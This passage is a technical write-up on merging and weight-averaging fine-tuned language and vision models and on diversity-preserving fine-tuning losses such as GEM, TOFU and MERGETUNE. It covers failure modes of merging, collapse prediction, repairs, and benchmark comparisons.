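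The temperature has to be fitted after the merge, because one fitted to the fine-tuned model is wrong for the average. For sampling, one can score each value of α at three or four temperatures. The merge runs only once per α, but each temperature requires new samples, and generating them takes most of the compute.

Tuning T separately for each model also makes the comparison fair. An averaged model that looks more diverse than the fine-tuned model at T = 1 may only have a flatter output distribution. If raising the fine-tuned model's temperature until the two models have the same entropy closes the gap in Pass@k, averaging has provided no benefit beyond temperature scaling.

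The benefits of changing the weights have mostly held up when researchers also changed the temperature. Dang and colleagues found that averaging had an advantage at all four temperatures they tested, and Zhang and colleagues found that restoring layers still increased variety at T = 1.5.

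## When averaging fails and what to do instead

A sweep over α exposes most failures of averaging, as long as the tests cover several skills and someone reads the raw outputs. The table lists each failure, its symptom, and the easiest way to check for it.

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Loss barrier between the parents | Scores at middle values of α fall below the straight line between the parents' scores | Test α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 |
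| Collapse | Repeated tokens, mixed languages or copied prompts, though both parents write normally | Read ten outputs and measure perplexity on ordinary text |
| Parents with different starting points | Gibberish at an even split | Compare the directions of matching weight matrices |
| Reordered vocabulary | Gibberish, though the parents share an ancestor | Compare the two token lists entry by entry |
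| Wrong prompt format or end token | A score of zero, or a jump between α = 0.9 and the original fine-tuned model | Run the merge at α = 1 and compare it with the original |
| Lost skill behind a good average | The mean score barely moves | Score each skill separately, including long written answers |
| Nothing to recover | Accuracy falls steadily as α goes down from 1 | Score both parents on the shifted data first |
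| Lost safety training | Toxicity rises or refusals disappear while knowledge scores improve | Repeat the chat model's safety tests |

The Turkish speech recogniser had nothing for averaging to recover. The Gemma and Qwen chat models lost safety training when mixed with their base models.

Comparing directions means computing the cosine similarity between each large weight matrix in one model and the matching matrix in the other. Two matrices trained from separate random starts have a similarity near 0. If fine-tuning moves a matrix by 5% of its length in an unrelated direction, its similarity to the original is still 0.999. If the vocabulary has been reordered, similarity is high everywhere except in the matrices that store one row per token.

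### Language models that collapse when merged

Merging models can fail even when they share a base model. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged specialists that came from the same base, such as the maths and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They averaged the specialists' changes to the base model, multiplied the average by a coefficient c, and added the result to the base. At c = 1 this is close to an even average of the specialists, and at c = 0 it is the base model. They merged only the MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers, and left everything else at its base value.

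The table shows what happened to the maths and coding pair. The six-test mean covers one set of maths problems and five multiple-choice tests.

| c | Six-test mean | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 68.1 | 83.8 | 38.2 | 56.7 |
| 0.3 | 63.4 | 69.2 | 29.0 | 33.5 |
| 0.5 | 49.5 | 23.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.7 | 35.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 28.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

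At c = 1 the merged model can't solve any problems, but its mean is 28.8 because guessing gets a quarter to a half of most multiple-choice questions right. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 8.6 to about 460,000. That is worse than the roughly 150,000 a model would get by giving every token in Qwen's vocabulary the same probability. In a separate coding test, the merged models produced runs of zeros, scraps of several languages, empty code blocks and repeated prompts.

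Milder damage is easier to miss. With TIES merging at c = 0.3, the six-test mean was 66.1, only two points below the base model, but the HumanEval score dropped from 56.7 to 42.1. One bad token can ruin a program, whereas answering a multiple-choice question takes only one comparison between options. A test suite of mostly multiple-choice questions is therefore a poor check on a merge.

### Predicting a collapse from the weights

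Lee and colleagues wanted a warning that needs no test runs. For each weight, they compute the variance of the specialists' changes. If one specialist raised a weight by 0.4 and another by 0.2, the variance is 0.01. If one raised it by 0.3 and the other lowered it by 0.3, the variance is 0.09, and if both raised it by 0.3, the variance is 0. They treat this disagreement as noise. Averaging K specialists divides the variance of the noise by K, and the coefficient c scales what is left, so the score is

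$$c\,\sqrt{I/K}$$

where I is the variance averaged over all the merged weights. Computing it for a seven-billion-weight model takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor.

They scored 22 merges from four model families. Seven were destructive, meaning perplexity exceeded 100 or the six-test mean fell more than ten points below the base model's. The other 15 did about as well as the base model or better. A score threshold of 0.0019 flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the harmless ones.

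They had set the threshold after the first nine merges and then predicted the outcomes of 14 more. They got 12 right, but predicting "harmless" every time would have been right nine times, because only five of the 14 merges were destructive. The score identified three of those five.

One of the two misses combined the coding model with its own instruction-tuned version, and the mean fell from 68.1 to 39.3. Those two models presumably share most of their changes, so the variance between them is small even if both have moved far from the base. The other miss combined a maths model with a finance model, and the mean fell to 37.0.

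The mean squared size of the changes worked better than their variance. It separated the destructive merges from the harmless ones in all 22 cases, and the smallest destructive value was 21 times the largest harmless one. Lee and colleagues found this on merges whose outcomes they already knew, so it needs testing on new merges. Only the mean squared size could work for averaging a model with its own starting point, because the variance score is always 0 when there is a single fine-tuned model.

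The risk of a failed merge grows with training. Lee and colleagues continued pre-training two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web pages and one on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the merged model's mean score was 55.4, close to the base model's 56.1. Another billion tokens at five times the learning rate made each model better in its own field, but the merged model's mean fell to 35.8, a drop that testing the two models separately would not have revealed.

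### A repair that mostly restores the base model

One remedy, PRISM, averages the specialists' weight changes and then shrinks the result. In each layer, it subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every weight's average change and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.02, a change of 0.05 becomes 0.03, −0.03 becomes −0.01, and 0.015 becomes zero. The amount is larger in layers where the specialists disagree more. In the maths and coding merge, PRISM changed only 0.1% of the weights, and its total change was 2.2% as large as plain averaging's.

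This raised the six-test mean from 49.5 back to 67.8, level with the base model, but the repaired model mostly lost the specialists' skills. On MATH-500 it scored 30.2, below the base model's 38.2 and far below the maths specialist's 53.6. In the separate coding test it scored 65.9 on HumanEval against the base model's 62.8, a difference of about five problems.

As a control, Lee and colleagues multiplied the plain average by one small number to match the overall size of PRISM's update. That also avoided the collapse, with a mean of 68.1 and 62.2 on HumanEval. So PRISM is a way to merge without breaking the model, but someone who wants both skills at full strength would do better to keep two models. PRISM also did nothing for the two merges that the score had missed. It does not change the plain average when little of the disagreement comes from changes in opposite directions, as was the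 case in both.

### Training further to reconnect two models

If a barrier separates a fine-tuned model from its starting model, more training might find weights that connect to both. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MERGETUNE*, try this with CLIP. They look for new weights w that minimise

$$L(w)+\lambda\,\lVert w-\theta_0\rVert^2+\mu\;\underset{s}{\text{mean}}\;L\big(\theta_1+s(w-\theta_1)\big)$$

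where L is the fine-tuning loss and s runs over a few evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The third term keeps the loss low along the line from the fine-tuned model to w. The second term should do the same for the line from the starting model, using the pre-training loss, but CLIP's training data is not public. Wang and colleagues therefore approximate that loss near the starting weights. If the slope there is zero and the curvature is equal in every direction, all that remains is the squared distance from $\theta_0$.

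This is closely related to averaging. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is a bowl centred on the fine-tuned weights, with curvature h along some direction. Setting the slope of the first two terms to zero gives

$$w=\frac{h\,\theta_1+2\lambda\,\theta_0}{h+2\lambda}$$

along that direction, which is a weighted average with a mixing share of h/(h + 2λ). With λ = 8, the share is 0.9 where h is 144 and 0.2 where h is 4. The result keeps the fine-tuned values where the task depends on them and goes back towards the starting values where it doesn't. Ordinary averaging uses the same share in every direction.

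The table shows accuracy for the CLIP ViT-B/16 model after end-to-end fine-tuning on ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet | Mean of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.3 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 53.7 |
| Weight average | 82.5 | 60.6 |
| MERGETUNE | 82.3 | 62.3 |
| MERGETUNE, then averaged with the starting model | 82.2 | 62.9 |

MERGETUNE was 1.7 points better than plain averaging under distribution shift and about the same on ImageNet. For the smaller ViT-B/32 model, the lead under shift was 2.2 points. Averaging had already gained seven points without extra training, so MERGETUNE's further gain is modest given that it requires a second full training run.

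The results in the table also count against the premise, because a serious barrier would have prevented plain averaging from beating both parents on both measures. Wang and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a conceptual drawing rather than a measured curve. Their indirect evidence is that TIES and DARE made several models worse when used to merge them with the starting model. That could be a fault of those methods, which are meant for combining specialists.

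In a second set of experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only a few vectors in CLIP's captions on 16 examples per class. CoOp, one method that does this, scored 82.7% on the classes it trained on but only 63.2% on new ones, compared with 74.2% for the original CLIP. MERGETUNE raised the score on new classes to 74.0% and lowered the score on the trained classes to 80.8%. Most of the gain seems to come from the distance penalty. KgCoOp, an older method that uses the same loss without the third term, scored 80.7% on the trained classes and 73.6% on new ones. When they removed the distance penalty instead, accuracy on new classes dropped sharply.

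The third term also takes the most compute, because the loss must be computed separately at each point on the line. With KgCoOp, training with five points took about three times as much compute as the original method, and training with ten took about five times as much.

### GEM, a loss with a built-in temperature

The alternative to averaging is to lose less diversity during fine-tuning. For every token in the training text, cross-entropy lowers the raw score of every other token in proportion to its probability, even if that token would also have been a reasonable choice. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the third is correct, their scores move in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1.

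*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) changes the size of these pushes with a loss called GEM, which uses probabilities sharpened at a temperature T below 1. At the paper's setting of T = 0.7, the pushes in the example become −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06, so the least likely token is pushed down less than under cross-entropy. GEM's pushes also shrink sooner as the correct token becomes more likely. When the correct token has a probability of 0.9 and one rival has 0.1, the push has a strength of 0.04 under GEM and 0.1 under cross-entropy.

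Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that this is the same as putting a temperature into the ordinary loss. With y for the correct token, $p_j$ for the model's probabilities and $q_j$ for the sharpened ones, which GEM holds fixed during the gradient step,

$$L_{\text{GEM}}=-\log p_y+\sum_j q_j\log p_j$$

The first term's derivative with respect to the raw score of token j is $p_j-1$ for the correct token and $p_j$ for the others. The second term's derivative is $q_j-p_j$. Adding them cancels $p_j$ and leaves $q_j-1$ for the correct token and $q_j$ for the others. Cross-entropy computed at temperature T and multiplied by T has the same derivative. In practice, one divides the scores by 0.7 during training but not when sampling.

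According to the theorem, if training ran to the exact minimum of the loss, a GEM model would match an ordinary model sampled at a temperature of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. This complicates one of Li and colleagues' arguments for GEM, which is that raising the temperature after training gives more probability to nonsensical tokens. Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that SFT stops long before that minimum, so the two models can differ, though experiments would have to show by how much.

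In the main experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions and answers. Mean token entropy was 0.76 after GEM and 0.42 after cross-entropy. On HumanEval, the two models had nearly the same pass rate on a single attempt (32.6% and 32.7%), but Pass@100 was 82.5% with GEM and 75.5% with cross-entropy. On chat questions, when a reward model picked the best of 32 answers, GEM's win rate against GPT-4 was 50.4%, compared with 47.3% for cross-entropy. The average score on six general tests was 0.3 points below the pre-trained model's after GEM and 1.5 points below after cross-entropy.

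The code and chat tests used a sampling temperature of 0.6 for every model. A cross-entropy model might have closed some of the Pass@100 gap at a higher temperature, since GEM in effect has a higher temperature built in. However, higher temperatures usually reduce single-attempt accuracy somewhat, and GEM lost none.

GEM adds almost no overhead for someone who is going to fine-tune anyway. Both losses took about 24 GPU-hours, and GEM needed about 2 GB more memory. Someone who already has a fine-tuned model would have to repeat the whole run to use GEM.

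### Why an entropy bonus doesn't do the same job

When Li and colleagues added an entropy reward to cross-entropy, a seemingly simpler way to preserve variety, the model put stray foreign words and code fragments in the middle of its sentences. They blame the entropy term's gradient, which becomes extremely large for tokens with tiny probabilities. Klypa and Cherednichenko show that this doesn't happen when the gradient is computed with respect to the raw scores, as training software does, because the gradient for a token's score approaches 0 as its probability does.

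The original worry still holds in a weaker form, because cross-entropy's downward push on a wrong token equals the token's probability p, so it fades too as p shrinks. The entropy bonus pushes upwards with a strength of p × (−ln p − H) times the bonus's weight, where H is the entropy of the whole distribution. At a weight of 0.1, which worked best for Li and colleagues, the upward push is stronger whenever −ln p is greater than 10 + H. This happens for wrong tokens with a probability below about 1 in 22,000, or somewhat lower when the model is uncertain. Llama 3 has 128,000 tokens, so the bonus can raise the scores of many useless ones, whereas GEM never raises the score of a wrong token.

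### TOFU and rare patterns

Klypa and Cherednichenko blame the loss of diversity on two things. The model forgets what it learned in pre-training, and it ignores uncommon patterns in the fine-tuning data. GEM addresses the first. For the second, they borrow a weighting from focal loss, which computer vision researchers developed for unbalanced data, and multiply GEM's gradient by

$$(1-p)^\gamma-\gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\ln p$$

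where p is the probability of the correct token. With γ = 2, the weight is 0.03 at p = 0.9, 1.22 at p = 0.1 and 1.07 at p = 0.01. Tokens that the model already predicts well hardly count, and moderately difficult ones count most. The combined loss is called TOFU, for Tempered Focal.

They fine-tuned six models, each from a different family and with 8 to 14 billion weights, on the Alpaca instruction set. On short writing prompts, they measured how much wording answers to the same prompt shared, on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaged over the six models, the overlap was 16 before fine-tuning, 44 after cross-entropy, 26 after GEM and 21 after TOFU. A language model rated the quality of the answers at an average of 4.1 out of 5 after cross-entropy and about 4.0 after either alternative. Scores on two factual tests hardly changed. The two models that already refused harmful requests, Qwen3-8B and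 Phi-4, did not become easier to misuse.

The maths results are more mixed. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B after fine-tuning on 100,000 worked problems. The first figure is coverage, or Pass@k, and the figure in brackets is the mean success rate, or Pass@1.

| Test | Cross-entropy | GEM | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.8 (54.2) | 83.2 (59.0) | 86.0 (53.8) |
| Minerva | 30.9 (15.1) | 34.9 (15.1) | 38.6 (14.7) |
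| GSM8K | 81.7 (60.1) | 76.2 (61.5) | 88.0 (46.8) |

TOFU had the best coverage in all nine combinations of three maths models and three tests. Its mean success rate was below that of cross-entropy in eight of them, usually by a few points at most, but by 13 points in one GSM8K comparison. GEM had lower coverage than cross-entropy on GSM8K for all three models. Li and colleagues had found the opposite, with GEM raising their Llama model's GSM8K pass rate over 16 samples from 88.8% to 91.1%. That model had trained on general instructions rather than maths, which may explain the difference. Given these mixed results, GEM's benefit on reasoning problems can't be assumed without a test.

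### Direct comparisons with weight averaging

MERGETUNE is the only one of these methods compared directly with WiSE-FT on the same models, and it scored about two points higher under distribution shift. In the video search study described earlier, averaging after training did about as well as a loss term that protects old abilities.

GEM and TOFU have not been compared with weight averaging. Li and colleagues compare GEM with cross-entropy, weight decay and noise added to the input embeddings, and Klypa and Cherednichenko compare TOFU with other losses. A useful experiment would fine-tune one model with cross-entropy and another with GEM on the same data, then average the weights of the cross-entropy model with those of an early checkpoint to make a third model. It would compare Pass@1 and Pass@k for the three models, each at its own best temperature.

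The benefits of GEM and averaging may overlap. Li and colleagues found that GEM's weights ended up closer to the pre-trained model than those from cross-entropy, and averaging with the starting model also shortens that distance. The two can still be combined, and the MERGETUNE results suggest that averaging can add a little even after a better training method, in that case 0.6 points under shift. Someone who no longer has the training data can only average. Someone about to start a run can switch to GEM with almost no overhead, save the early checkpoints, and average afterwards if a sweep finds an improvement.
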